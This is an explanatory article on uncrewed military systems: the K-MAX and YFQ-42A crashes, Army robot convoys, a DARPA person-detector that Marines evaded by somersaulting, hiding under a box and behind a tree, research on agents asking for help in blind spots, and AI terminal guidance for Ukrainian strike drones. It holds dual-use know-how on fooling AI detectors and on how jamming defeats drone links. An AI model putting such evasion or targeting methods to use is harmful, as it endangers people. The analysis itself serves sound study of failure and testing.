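Armed forces also use uncrewed vehicles to move food, water and ammunition, mainly to keep soldiers off roads where an enemy plants bombs. The load, the wind and the state of the road change from trip to trip, so a supply run can be harder to automate than it looks, even though, unlike in a battle, the vehicle travels between known places and attacks nobody. Crews used to deal with those changes, often without having it in their job descriptions.

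### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

The K-MAX is a twin-rotor cargo helicopter. Its maker, Kaman, worked with Lockheed Martin on a version that flies without a pilot, and the U.S. Marine Corps began using it in Afghanistan in November 2011. The Marines planned a six-month deployment and then extended it several times. By May 2012, two of the helicopters had delivered more than a million pounds of cargo, flying six missions a day, according to Lockheed Martin figures in Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos*. The heaviest load weighed 4,200 pounds. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013) reports more than 1,300 missions over nearly two years before the first crash.

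A team of Marines and Lockheed contractors ran the flights, JustHelicopters reported. They launched the helicopter from a main base with its cargo hanging underneath in a net. It flew itself to a preset location, descended, delivered the load and returned. The operators monitored the flight remotely and could take control, but only people near the landing zone could feel the wind there or watch the load directly.

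*Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) describes the accident based on the military investigators' report. On the evening of 5 June 2013, a K-MAX was carrying 2,000 pounds of food rations to an outpost in Helmand province. The operators expected a headwind of 15 miles an hour at the destination, but the helicopter met a tailwind and its load began to swing. They tried to use the weathervane effect, in which wind pushing on the tail turns an aircraft's nose into the wind. The swinging grew worse and brought the helicopter down on the landing zone. Nobody was hurt, but the Marines lost an aircraft worth $11.1 million.

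A reversed wind greatly affects a slow aircraft. If a helicopter approaches at 20 miles an hour over the ground, air flows past it at 35 miles an hour in a 15-mile-an-hour headwind, but at only 5 in a tailwind of the same strength. At the lower airspeed, the helicopter needs more power to stay up, and its tail does much less to keep it pointing forwards.

The swinging load also makes timing important. A load on a line of length $L$ swings like a pendulum, with a period of

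$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For an invented line length of 15 metres, the period is about 7.8 seconds. A pilot can damp the swing by moving the helicopter at the right moment in each cycle. The same movement made half a period late, or about four seconds, pushes the load in the direction it is already going and makes the swing bigger.

Investigators concluded that the K-Max helicopter crash in Afghanistan was preventable and that the pilots had intervened too slowly. They also found that personnel near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the pilots at Camp Bastion, the main base, that the helicopter was out of control. The helicopter could not recover by itself because of its "insufficient programming", according to their report, quoted in UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*.

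The first public accounts had suggested that operator error did not cause the crash. A Marine spokesman said that the helicopter was delivering cargo without a pilot's input, according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) took this as "ruling out pilot error". But once conditions went beyond what the software could handle, only the operators could regain control, so they could err by doing nothing.

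The pilots were slow to react, but they were not solely to blame. They had been told to expect a headwind, and observers at the outpost who could see the trouble did not tell them about it. The helicopter in effect relied on these observers as sensors, but the team had no dependable way to get their information to the pilots. Investigators recommended better communication with the observers and training in how to respond to a swinging load. The Marine Corps said it had introduced procedures to address every finding. Such procedures help only if an operator notices the problem in time, and UAS Vision's list of the recommendations does not include a change to the software.

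### Why a controller needs to know the load

An autopilot uses a stored model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move the controls. The model includes the aircraft's weight and its centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance. Both change as the aircraft burns fuel or drops cargo, and when technicians install new equipment. If nobody updates the model, the autopilot can calculate correctly and still give the wrong command.

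Suppose an autopilot's model puts a jet's weight at 2,200 kilograms, but the jet has burned fuel and weighs only 2,000. To make a turn at 4 g, four times the force of gravity, the autopilot commands the lift a 2,200-kilogram jet would need. The lighter jet turns at $4 \times 2{,}200/2{,}000 = 4.4$ g. If its structure can take only 4.2 g, programming that limit into the autopilot will not protect it, because the commanded 4 g is within the limit.

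The position of the weight affects whether an aircraft is stable. When a gust raises the nose of a fixed-wing aircraft, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at a place called the neutral point. If the centre of gravity is ahead of that point, the extra lift pushes the tail up and the nose back down. Engineers express this tendency as the static margin:

$$\text{static margin} = \frac{x_{\text{np}} - x_{\text{cg}}}{\bar{c}}$$

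Here $x_{\text{np}}$ and $x_{\text{cg}}$ are the distances from the nose to the neutral point and the centre of gravity, and $\bar{c}$ is the average width of the wing from front to back. An aircraft with a positive margin tends to return to its original angle, while one with a negative margin tends to keep turning away.

A hypothetical aircraft weighs 2,000 kilograms and has a wing 2 metres wide from front to back. Its neutral point is 5 metres from the nose and its centre of gravity is at 4.8 metres, so its static margin is $(5.0 - 4.8)/2$, or 10 per cent. Technicians then install equipment in the tail, 7.8 metres from the nose.

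| Added equipment (kg) | Centre of gravity (metres from nose) | Static margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 10% |
| 50 | 4.87 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 4.94 | 2.9% |
| 150 | 5.01 | −0.5% |

An extra 100 kilograms is only 5 per cent of the aircraft's weight but removes more than two thirds of the margin. If the autopilot still assumes a 10 per cent margin, a given movement of the tail surfaces will eventually tilt the aircraft about three and a half times as far as its model predicts, unless something corrects it.

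Autopilots correct themselves by measuring how the aircraft responds and adjusting the controls. Many fighters have a negative static margin by design, which makes them more agile, and their computers keep them steady with constant small control movements. This feedback can hide a modest error in the autopilot's model of the aircraft for many flights. It fails when the error is too large or the controls have already moved as far as they can.

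### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed American fighters. On 6 April 2026, one crashed at the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review by the company and the Air Force attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. General Atomics changed the software, and test flights resumed on 20 May.

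The fault behind the YFQ-42A crash was in the autopilot, the software that handles the basics of flying, which had the wrong figures. A separate program, the "AI pilot", chooses manoeuvres on broad directions from a human operator. Even a flawless AI pilot would have depended on the faulty autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the AI pilot is being developed by Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which makes the V-BAT drone.

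In an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, aircraft division president David Alexander said the company's standard autopilot had made close to 700,000 flights. Those flights were on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for sharp turns, and that autopilot had made only about 43 flights. It is an inversion autopilot, which works backwards through a model from the desired motion to the control movements that would produce it, so it depends heavily on the model being right. The older autopilot's record is therefore poor evidence about the new one, and 43 flights can cover few combinations of fuel, load, speed and manoeuvre.

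General Atomics and the Air Force have not published a full accident report or said publicly what the wrong values were or where they came from. Someone may have entered the wrong load before take-off, a fuel sensor may have misread, or the software may have mishandled correct data. These faults would need different remedies. A second person could check a typed figure, and sensors in the landing gear could weigh the aircraft before take-off, but neither check would catch a program that miscalculates the effect of burning fuel in flight. The software change suggests a programming fault but does not prove one, because programmers can also change software to reject implausible inputs.

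Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response justified accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That is a reasonable defence of a crash that hurt nobody and exposed a fault before the aircraft entered service. But without the details, builders of other aircraft can learn little from the crash beyond a general warning about weight and balance.

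### Trucks that follow a lead vehicle

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan also led the U.S. Army to develop trucks that could drive in convoy without crews. In 2017 it set up the Expedient Leader Follower programme, which put driving kits on the Palletized Load System, a heavy truck built by Oshkosh. Soldiers drive the lead vehicle, which leaves an electronic trail of "breadcrumbs". Each truck behind it detects the trail and copies the leader's path, with a computer operating its accelerator, brakes and steering, according to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021).

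When all the trucks behind a leader follow its path instead of the truck in front, their errors need not add up. If nine trucks each followed the one ahead and cut a corner by half a metre more than it did, the ninth would cut it by four and a half metres.

The trail shows where the leader drove, but the road may have changed since. If nine followers keep 50 metres apart at 40 kilometres an hour, the last one reaches the same spot about 40 seconds after the leader, which is long enough for a car or a herd of goats to get in the way. The followers have cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect such obstacles. But Army Times reported that the followers did not stop at stop signs or make left turns on their own, so the Army kept them off civilian roads. A leader may turn left through a gap in traffic that closes before the fifth truck arrives.

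Dust makes the choice of spacing harder. On a dirt road, each truck can throw up a cloud that scatters the laser light from the lidar on the truck behind. Larger gaps give the dust time to settle, but they also make the trail older and leave more room for other vehicles to cut in. Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021), officers and a developer involved in the work, claim in *The Future is now at JRTC* that the trucks had driven "on any surface and in any conditions" as if each had a full crew, but they give no results for dust to support this.

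Load matters on the road as well. The Army's goal was for a light armoured vehicle to lead nine fully loaded trucks, and a bend that is safe for the leader may be too fast for a follower. In a simple model that ignores skidding and suspension, a vehicle tips over in a bend of radius $r$ at the speed

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{g\,r\,w}{2h}}$$

where $w$ is the distance between its left and right wheels and $h$ is the height of its centre of gravity. With $r$ at 40 metres and $w$ at 2 metres, a truck whose centre of gravity is 1.5 metres up tips at about 58 kilometres an hour. If a tall load raises that point to 2 metres, the truck tips at about 50. A follower that copied the leader's speed would need to know what it was carrying.

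Soldiers of the 41st Transportation Company tested the trucks at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in monthly missions of three to five days. Developers made quick changes based on their feedback, such as adding grid lines to the remote-driving cameras within 90 days of the soldiers' request. By late 2021, the trucks had covered at least 2,000 miles without a soldier driving, although soldiers rode along. If an obstacle, a breakdown or an ambush stopped the convoy, a soldier could take over and drive around the problem.

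The distance that trucks drive themselves is hard to interpret without knowing how often a soldier took over. Two takeovers in 2,000 miles would suggest that the trucks were almost ready to travel without a crew, while 200 would mean that a soldier had to step in every 10 miles on average. Neither Army Times nor Johnson and colleagues give that number. Army Times describes nine followers per convoy as typical, but Johnson and colleagues, one of whom commanded the company, write that it trained with four and that nine was a goal for the 2030s. The company's 60 trucks would need 12 crewed leaders with four followers each, or six with nine followers each.

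### The jobs that drivers did

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), from the American policy institute RAND, compares three ways of automating a convoy.

| Type of convoy | Soldiers in the trucks | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | One in the driver's seat of each follower, watching the automation | 28% |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck only | 37% |
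| Fully autonomous | None | 78% |

Moving from the minimally manned convoy to the partially unmanned one adds only nine percentage points, and it removes the person who can act when a follower meets something it cannot handle. Shawn McKay, who led the study, pointed out that one halted truck can leave the whole convoy exposed to attack. This is more likely in longer convoys. If, for illustration, each follower independently has a 2 per cent chance of such a halt on a trip, at least one halt occurs on about 8 per cent of trips with four followers and 17 per cent with nine.

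RAND therefore recommended keeping a soldier in each truck as an interim step toward convoys with fewer soldiers. A soldier who watches a truck drive itself for hours may lose vigilance, as Patriot crews did, and the percentages do not account for this risk. RAND also warned that pressure to save soldiers' lives could push the Army to adopt the trucks before solving their problems.

Convoy crews guard their trucks as well as drive them. The National Guard described a crewed convoy in which a tanker truck broke down as darkness was falling and the danger of bombs was rising. Three security vehicles surrounded it within minutes, contractors recovered it, and the convoy was moving again within 25 minutes. In the Army's planned convoy, nine uncrewed trucks would follow a lead vehicle carrying a driver, a commander and a gunner. Those three could not guard a disabled truck and escort the other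 eight at the same time, so the convoy would need more escorts or have to abandon the truck.

The Army planned to give the former drivers other work. Taking the crews out of a seven-truck convoy frees 14 to 21 soldiers, who could escort it in better-armoured vehicles, according to C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018). Johnson and colleagues likewise write that the technology was not meant to reduce the number of soldiers in truck companies. This plan keeps the guards only as long as nobody later cuts the drivers' posts to save money.

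Drivers also do small jobs that planners can easily overlook. A driver may smell hot brakes, hear a strap come loose, feel a tyre going soft or wipe mud off a lamp. In an uncrewed truck, a sensor must detect each problem and somebody must come from another vehicle to fix it. A loose strap that a crew could fix in two minutes can stop an uncrewed convoy in a dangerous place. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) concluded that follower vehicles would have to be more reliable than crewed ones.

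### The programme since 2023

In 2021 the Army planned to equip six truck companies with follower kits. Two years later it ended the programme and paid to turn the test trucks back into ordinary ones, Breaking Defense reported. It then looked for commercial driving systems instead of developing its own. In December 2023 it awarded three companies $14.8 million for prototypes (Higgins, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, 2023). By February 2025, Carnegie Robotics and Forterra were competing to build the new system (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*, 2025).

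The Army has since picked Carnegie Robotics to provide autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, around spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. It had earlier planned to do this in early fiscal 2028. In June 2026, months before the unit was due to receive its trucks, the Army asked Carnegie Robotics alone for a proposal for a ten-year production contract, according to a notice on SamSearch (2026). Soldiers' experience with the trucks may therefore come too late to shape the contract's terms.

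The notice lists three ways of driving: in convoy, by remote control, and along a planned route of waypoints. On a planned route, a truck may have no crewed vehicle ahead of it, so no driver has just checked that the road is clear and any bridges are intact. A soldier could take over by remote control, but only while the radio link works, and an enemy may jam it.

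## A detection robot that Marines learned to walk past

Nobody had planned for the tailwind that the K-MAX helicopter met in Afghanistan. In an exercise for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, eight U.S. Marines deliberately created conditions that the designers of a people-detecting robot had not planned for either. Scharre (2023) recounts the exercise in *Four Battlegrounds* as he heard it from Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

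The detector came from a DARPA programme called Squad X, which aimed to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings, including people approaching them. Root told Scharre that people are harder to recognise than tanks because their outline changes when they walk or carry a weapon, while a tank looks the same when it moves. So a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the robot to give it training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, Business Insider reported, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win.

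All eight Marines won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, where Root could hear them giggling the whole way. Another Marine stripped a fir tree and walked behind its branches with his smile visible, according to the book passage in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Task & Purpose doesn't describe how the other three won.

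DARPA appears to have published no test report, so the story depends on Root's memory. It is unclear when the exercise took place, how often the robot detected people who simply walked up to it, or how often it raised false alarms. The result is still too one-sided to attribute to luck. Even counting each pair as one attempt, the Marines made six attempts, and a detector that caught 40 per cent of such attempts would miss all six less than 5 per cent of the time.

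The robot probably missed the somersaulting Marines for the same reason in every image, rather than at random. Suppose instead that it checked one image a second, and that each image gave it an independent 1 per cent chance of recognising a somersaulting Marine. If he covered 300 metres at a metre a second, it would check 300 images, and its chance of recognising him at least once would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent.

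### What the detector had learned

According to Scharre, the robot had learned to detect people walking. DARPA has not described the software in detail, but detectors of this kind generally learn in the same way. Engineers mark the people in many images. The program scores each image, compares its answers with the marks, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the errors. Using any visible feature that usually accompanies a person will reduce the errors, even if that feature has little to do with being a person.

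Several quite different detectors can look equally good on six days of similar images. For example, imagine two detectors that add up points for three features and raise an alarm when the total reaches five. Detector A gives two points for an upright outline, four for swinging legs and one for a face. Detector B gives one point for the outline, one for the legs and five for the face.

| What the camera sees | Detector A | Detector B |
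|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 0 |
| Marine walking towards the camera | 7, alarm | 7, alarm |
| Marine behind a fir tree, face showing | 3 | 6, alarm |
| Somersaulting Marine, face showing briefly | 1 | 5, alarm |
| Two Marines under a box | 0 | 0 |

Both detectors get the first two rows right, so training on those scenes wouldn't favour either. If some of the Marines walked away from the camera during the six days, some images showed no faces, and legs were the more reliable clue. Training would then have favoured detector A, which fails on the fir tree. A real detector has far more weights, and they don't correspond neatly to legs or faces, so an engineer can't tell which clues it uses just by looking at the weights.

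The box is a different problem, because no part of a person was visible. A human guard would have been suspicious of a box that moved across a road by itself with giggling coming from inside. Training the robot on more pictures of people would not have helped much. An alarm for anything that moved closer would have caught the box, but it would also have gone off for dogs and blowing litter.

Scharre warns against "mistaking performance for competence". People who see a machine spot every walking Marine for six days naturally assume it knows what a person is, because a human who could do that would know.

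### Distribution shift

The somersaults were a case of distribution shift, because the robot's training data showed people walking. Holding back some images for testing is a standard precaution, but it can't reveal the problem if all the images come from the same six days, because the test images then have the same gaps as the training images.

Suppose a detector misses a fraction $e_0$ of people in familiar poses and $e_1$ of people in unfamiliar ones, and a fraction $q$ of the people it meets are in unfamiliar poses. Its overall miss rate is

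$$e = (1-q)\,e_0 + q\,e_1$$

With invented values of 2 per cent for $e_0$ and 90 per cent for $e_1$, the same detector performs as follows:

| Setting | Share in unfamiliar poses | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test on images like the training images | 0% | 2% |
| Ordinary patrol | 5% | 6.4% |
| Street fighting, with people crouching and crawling | 50% | 46% |
| Opponents who know the weakness | 100% | 90% |

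On a civilian road, $q$ depends mostly on chance and habit, but in war an enemy can choose it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the military's real problem is working in an "inherently adversarial environment", where people can always change their behaviour. The Marines had six days in front of the robot to think about how to evade it, which an enemy might not get, but their tricks were simple enough to find by trial and error.

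### When two situations look the same

More varied training images would probably have helped the robot detect somersaulting Marines, but they would not help a machine that receives exactly the same input in two situations that call for different actions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) examines that problem. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with numerical rewards, often in a simulator.

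Their example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road, the car has no way to represent an ambulance, so the road looks the same to the car whether or not an ambulance is behind it. The car keeps driving confidently when it should pull over. No amount of practice in the simulator can fix this.

In their notation, $s_{\text{real}}$ is a real situation and $s_{\text{sim}}$ is what the agent can represent of it. Several real situations can map to the same $s_{\text{sim}}$. The agent's learned action is $\pi(s_{\text{sim}})$, and the function $A$ equals 1 if an action is unacceptable in a real situation and 0 if it is acceptable. The state $s_{\text{sim}}$ is a blind spot if

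$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \mapsto s_{\text{sim}} \ \text{ such that } \ A\big(s_{\text{real}},\, \pi(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1$$

Under this definition, an agent has a blind spot when its action is wrong in at least one of the real situations it can't tell apart. The general meaning of a blind spot also covers what a crew or test team fails to check.

Under this definition, one unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can rule it out. If an ambulance is present in one out of every 200 streets that look the same to the car, a supervisor who watches 100 of them has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

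### Learning when to ask for help

Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the agent learn which states were risky, so that it could ask for help in them. The method has four steps:

1. An expert who can see the whole situation gives feedback. In one version, the expert watches the agent and stops it when it does something unacceptable. In another, the expert performs the task and the agent records where it would have acted differently.
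2. A statistical procedure estimates how unreliable the feedback is and combines conflicting reports about each state. A different action by the expert, for example, may be only another acceptable choice.
3. A classifier uses the combined reports to estimate the chance that other states, including ones the agent has never visited, are blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers give the classifier extra copies of the known ones, then adjust its alarm threshold to compensate.
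4. When the agent reaches a state whose estimated risk is above the threshold, it asks the expert what to do.

The third step works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. The car has no category for ambulances, but it may detect that a vehicle is unusually large or brightly coloured. If a truck carrying soldiers and a truck carrying refugees have identical tarpaulins, the classifier cannot distinguish them from camera images.

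The researchers tested the method on two simple video games. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, the agent learned to fly high between pipes. They then added copper pipes, near which flying high brought a large penalty, but the agent couldn't distinguish copper from steel. These are the results with a lenient expert, who objected only to the more serious mistakes:

| How the agent decided when to ask | Average reward | Share of moves on which it asked |
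|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.66 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Never asked | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with the expert then reviewing the differences | −373.46 | 5% |

The agent that learned from corrections asked the expert on 14 per cent of its moves, which closed about 58 per cent of the gap between never asking and always asking. This saved much of the expert's time, but the agent was still far from safe.

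The bottom row is the most surprising, because reviewing the demonstrations gave the agent more accurate information but made it perform worse than if it had never asked. The expert always flew low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations included no dangerous high positions. At the start of each approach, the expert's review correctly marked the agent's different choice as acceptable, so the agent didn't ask, flew high, and reached positions it had no feedback on. Without the review, it treated every difference as a warning and asked more often.

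The Marines' six days of walking had a similar gap. The walking provided good examples of the behaviour the designers expected, but it didn't show what would happen if somebody tried to get past the robot.

Corrections avoid some of this because somebody watches the agent make its own mistakes, but they did not fully solve the problem even in the games. In the other game, which involved catching falling fruit, the researchers measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of blind spots it finds and has a maximum of 1. On states it had not seen before, the classifier scored 0.52 with corrections from a lenient expert. It scored 0.70 with feedback on randomly chosen states, but the researchers point out that nobody would supervise a machine that way.

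The expert in these experiments was another program, not a human. It had already learned the best action in every state and was always available. A soldier supervising a real machine would be slower and sometimes wrong, and could not correct a drone that had lost its radio link. Letting a real weapon make mistakes so that somebody can correct them is also acceptable only on a range, where conditions may again differ from those in war.

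### Known unknowns

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to military systems generally. He argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the four most common ways data fall short. The examples here are invented, except those from the Marines' exercise.

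| Data problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | A cardboard box hides the two Marines inside it |
| Low quality | Fog and headlight glare blur the image from a patrol robot |
| Incorrect or false | An enemy transmits a fake position signal to a scout drone |
| Different from the development data | The Marines somersault, after six days of walking |

Combat makes all four more likely. Smoke, dust and damage degrade sensors, and opponents hide or send false signals. Conditions also keep changing, as drone makers in Ukraine have found with decoys and the seasons. Developers can't collect much of the relevant data before a war begins, and no one can safely stage a war in full.

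Simulators can supply some of what is missing, but they have gaps too. DSIAC's *a new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy*, from a Pentagon technical information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast and suddenly receives very different sensor data. Developers could also deliberately collect unusual examples. In Breaking Defense (2020), a specialist named Biltgen asked whether they should "bias training data towards the weird stuff", since a war would almost certainly produce things they had never seen. However, a detector trained on many Marines disguised as trees may start raising false alarms at real trees.

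In October 2020, an executive presented software that was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. In the company's own video, the software marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if testing has revealed it, according to the article, but otherwise they may have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

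Holland Michel concludes that such failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Both can be true because people can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is. I. J. Good developed a method for this from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a team has $N$ film clips, and $n_1$ kinds of situation appear in only one clip each, the chance that the next clip shows an entirely new kind is roughly $n_1/N$. With 60 such kinds in 2,000 clips, the chance is about 3 per cent.

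The estimate holds only if the next clip comes from the same source as the others. The six days of film showed little except Marines walking, so hardly any kind of situation would have appeared exactly once. The estimate would therefore have been close to zero the night before all eight Marines got past the robot.

In a press release from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This overstates both how unusual and how unforeseeable the failures are. The Patriot's crew at Dhahran also didn't foresee its clock error, which involved no machine learning. And the Marines found several ways past the robot within a day once they were offered a prize. The exact trick would have been hard to predict, but it was not hard to predict that a detector trained on walking people would miss people who weren't walking.

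That difference affects who is responsible. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure they could not specifically have anticipated, even though everyone knows that such systems fail, which may itself be a reason to expect harm. A developer who had people try to defeat a system, and restricted its use to the conditions they tried, has a much better defence than one who never looked for failures.

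### How current vision models perform

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the exercise did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has changed a great deal since then. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, learn from vast numbers of captioned pictures from the internet. *Text-guided Controllable Diffusion for Realistic Camouflage Images Generation* (2025) explains that they can recognise many things without special training for the task. Their training pictures probably include many acrobats and people in tree costumes, so a current model would probably do better against the somersaults and the fir tree, but none of the recent measurements described here repeats the exercise.

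Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models on damaged images. They applied 49 kinds of distortion, including fog, frost, snow and rain, most of them at three strengths, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the images. On the more visual of two question sets, between about 64 and 90 per cent of the mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. This shows robustness to conditions that used to cause a lot of trouble.

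The remaining failures were large and hard to predict by eye. Severe darkening lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur, like looking through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1. Resampling, a routine step when software resizes an image, caused some of the largest drops, and the worst drop for any model was 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than any weather effect at full strength. A test team that judged difficulty by how bad an image looked would therefore focus on the wrong cases, and changing how a robot's camera resizes images could reduce its performance more than heavy snow would.

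High scores on such questions also overstate how much a model uses the picture. One of the smaller models answered 88 per cent correctly with the original pictures and about 40 per cent with no picture, by relying on the wording. The benchmark is also limited as evidence about the robot because it tests answers to questions, not the detection of people, and covers fairly small models that anyone can download, not the most capable ones. Larger models in the test were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

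Camouflage remains difficult for AI models. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures like those in colour-blindness tests, where a shape differs from its background only in the colour of its dots. People did much better than the models, especially when the colours were similar. Training the models to match each hidden shape with its plain silhouette improved their recognition of whole shapes. Other teams have built models for camouflaged scenes, but *Camouflage-aware Image-Text Retrieval via Expert Collaboration* (2026) finds that these mostly generate text, such as dialogue, and that reliably matching descriptions to camouflaged images is still largely unsolved.

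A detector that catches more hidden people may also report more people who aren't there. Self-driving cars still have a similar problem after years of road trials. According to GCSP (2026), a security-policy centre in Geneva, the largest category of their crashes involves possible false detections, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and the vehicle behind runs into it. Other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in 50 per cent of their crashes, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. These figures alone don't prove that every car hit from behind had braked for nothing. The cause of the false detections is unknown, though some evidence suggests that shadows are involved.

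False alarms matter less if a person checks them. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) writes that algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. A robot that watches every direction all night and wakes a soldier when it is unsure could be useful even if the soldier has better judgment.

Some researchers are working on detectors that can return no answer. *CFCamo* (2026) proposes a "detect-or-abstain" framework for camouflaged objects, which resembles the 2018 idea of an agent that asks for help. But a squad can check only so many uncertain sightings in a night. An enemy who notices that a moving box brings a soldier out to look can keep sending boxes until the squad stops checking.

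## AI-guided strike drones in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian soldiers have had years to learn how to defeat each other's drones. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A common defence is jamming, which blocks the pilot's commands with radio noise. Drone makers responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to its target without the pilot's help in the last stretch of flight.

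### Why software took over the last stretch

A pilot may be 10 kilometres from the target, while the jammer stands right beside it. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. When the drone is 100 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the distance term is 10,000. A jammer with a thousandth of the pilot's power would then arrive ten times as strong. The drone also descends as it attacks, so hills, trees and buildings can block the signal. Both problems are worst near the target, where the pilot most needs control.

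With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object in the video while the link still works. The software stores what the object looks like, searches for the best match near its expected position in the next image, and steers towards it. It repeats this many times a second until impact. Searching only near the expected position saves computing power, as the Patriot's range gate did, but the software can lose an object that disappears behind smoke or turns sharply.

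In late 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of domestic AI systems on only a small part of its drone fleet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Trench Art dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range winged drones to 2026. Low prices helped, with one Ukrainian company selling a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank, about 20 kilometres away, without AI help.

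### From launch to impact

A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the technology as "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The software performs particular tasks, and people make the decisions between them. In a typical FPV attack, locking on to the target is the last decision a person can be sure of making.

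| Step | What a person decides | What the surroundings can break |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Which area to attack, and with which drone and software | Training images from another season, an unfamiliar camera |
| Launch | When to launch | Cold batteries, ice, a faulty catapult |
| Flight to the area | The route, and the steering while the radio works | Jammed satellite navigation or commands |
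| Search | Whether an object in the video is a target | Smoke, fog, snow, decoys, wrecks |
| Lock-on | Which object to mark, and whether to attack | A poor picture, a hurried or inexperienced pilot |
| Final approach | Whether to call off the attack, if the link still works | Smoke, trees, people who arrive after the lock-on |
| Afterwards | Whether to attack again | No video of the last seconds |

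Cold reduces the energy a battery can deliver. If a drone can reach targets 20 kilometres away in summer and frost cuts its usable energy by 30 per cent, it will come down after about 14 kilometres. A crew that plans with the summer range loses the drone before its guidance software can make a difference.

Changes of season and place also expose recognition software to the distribution shift that the Marines exploited. CSIS reports that in the first months of the full-scale invasion, a team of Ukrainian volunteers, later called Avengers, trained software on video from fixed roadside cameras to recognise Russian vehicles. The models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along those roads. The team had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. Its image-labelling rules now cover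 season and resolution.

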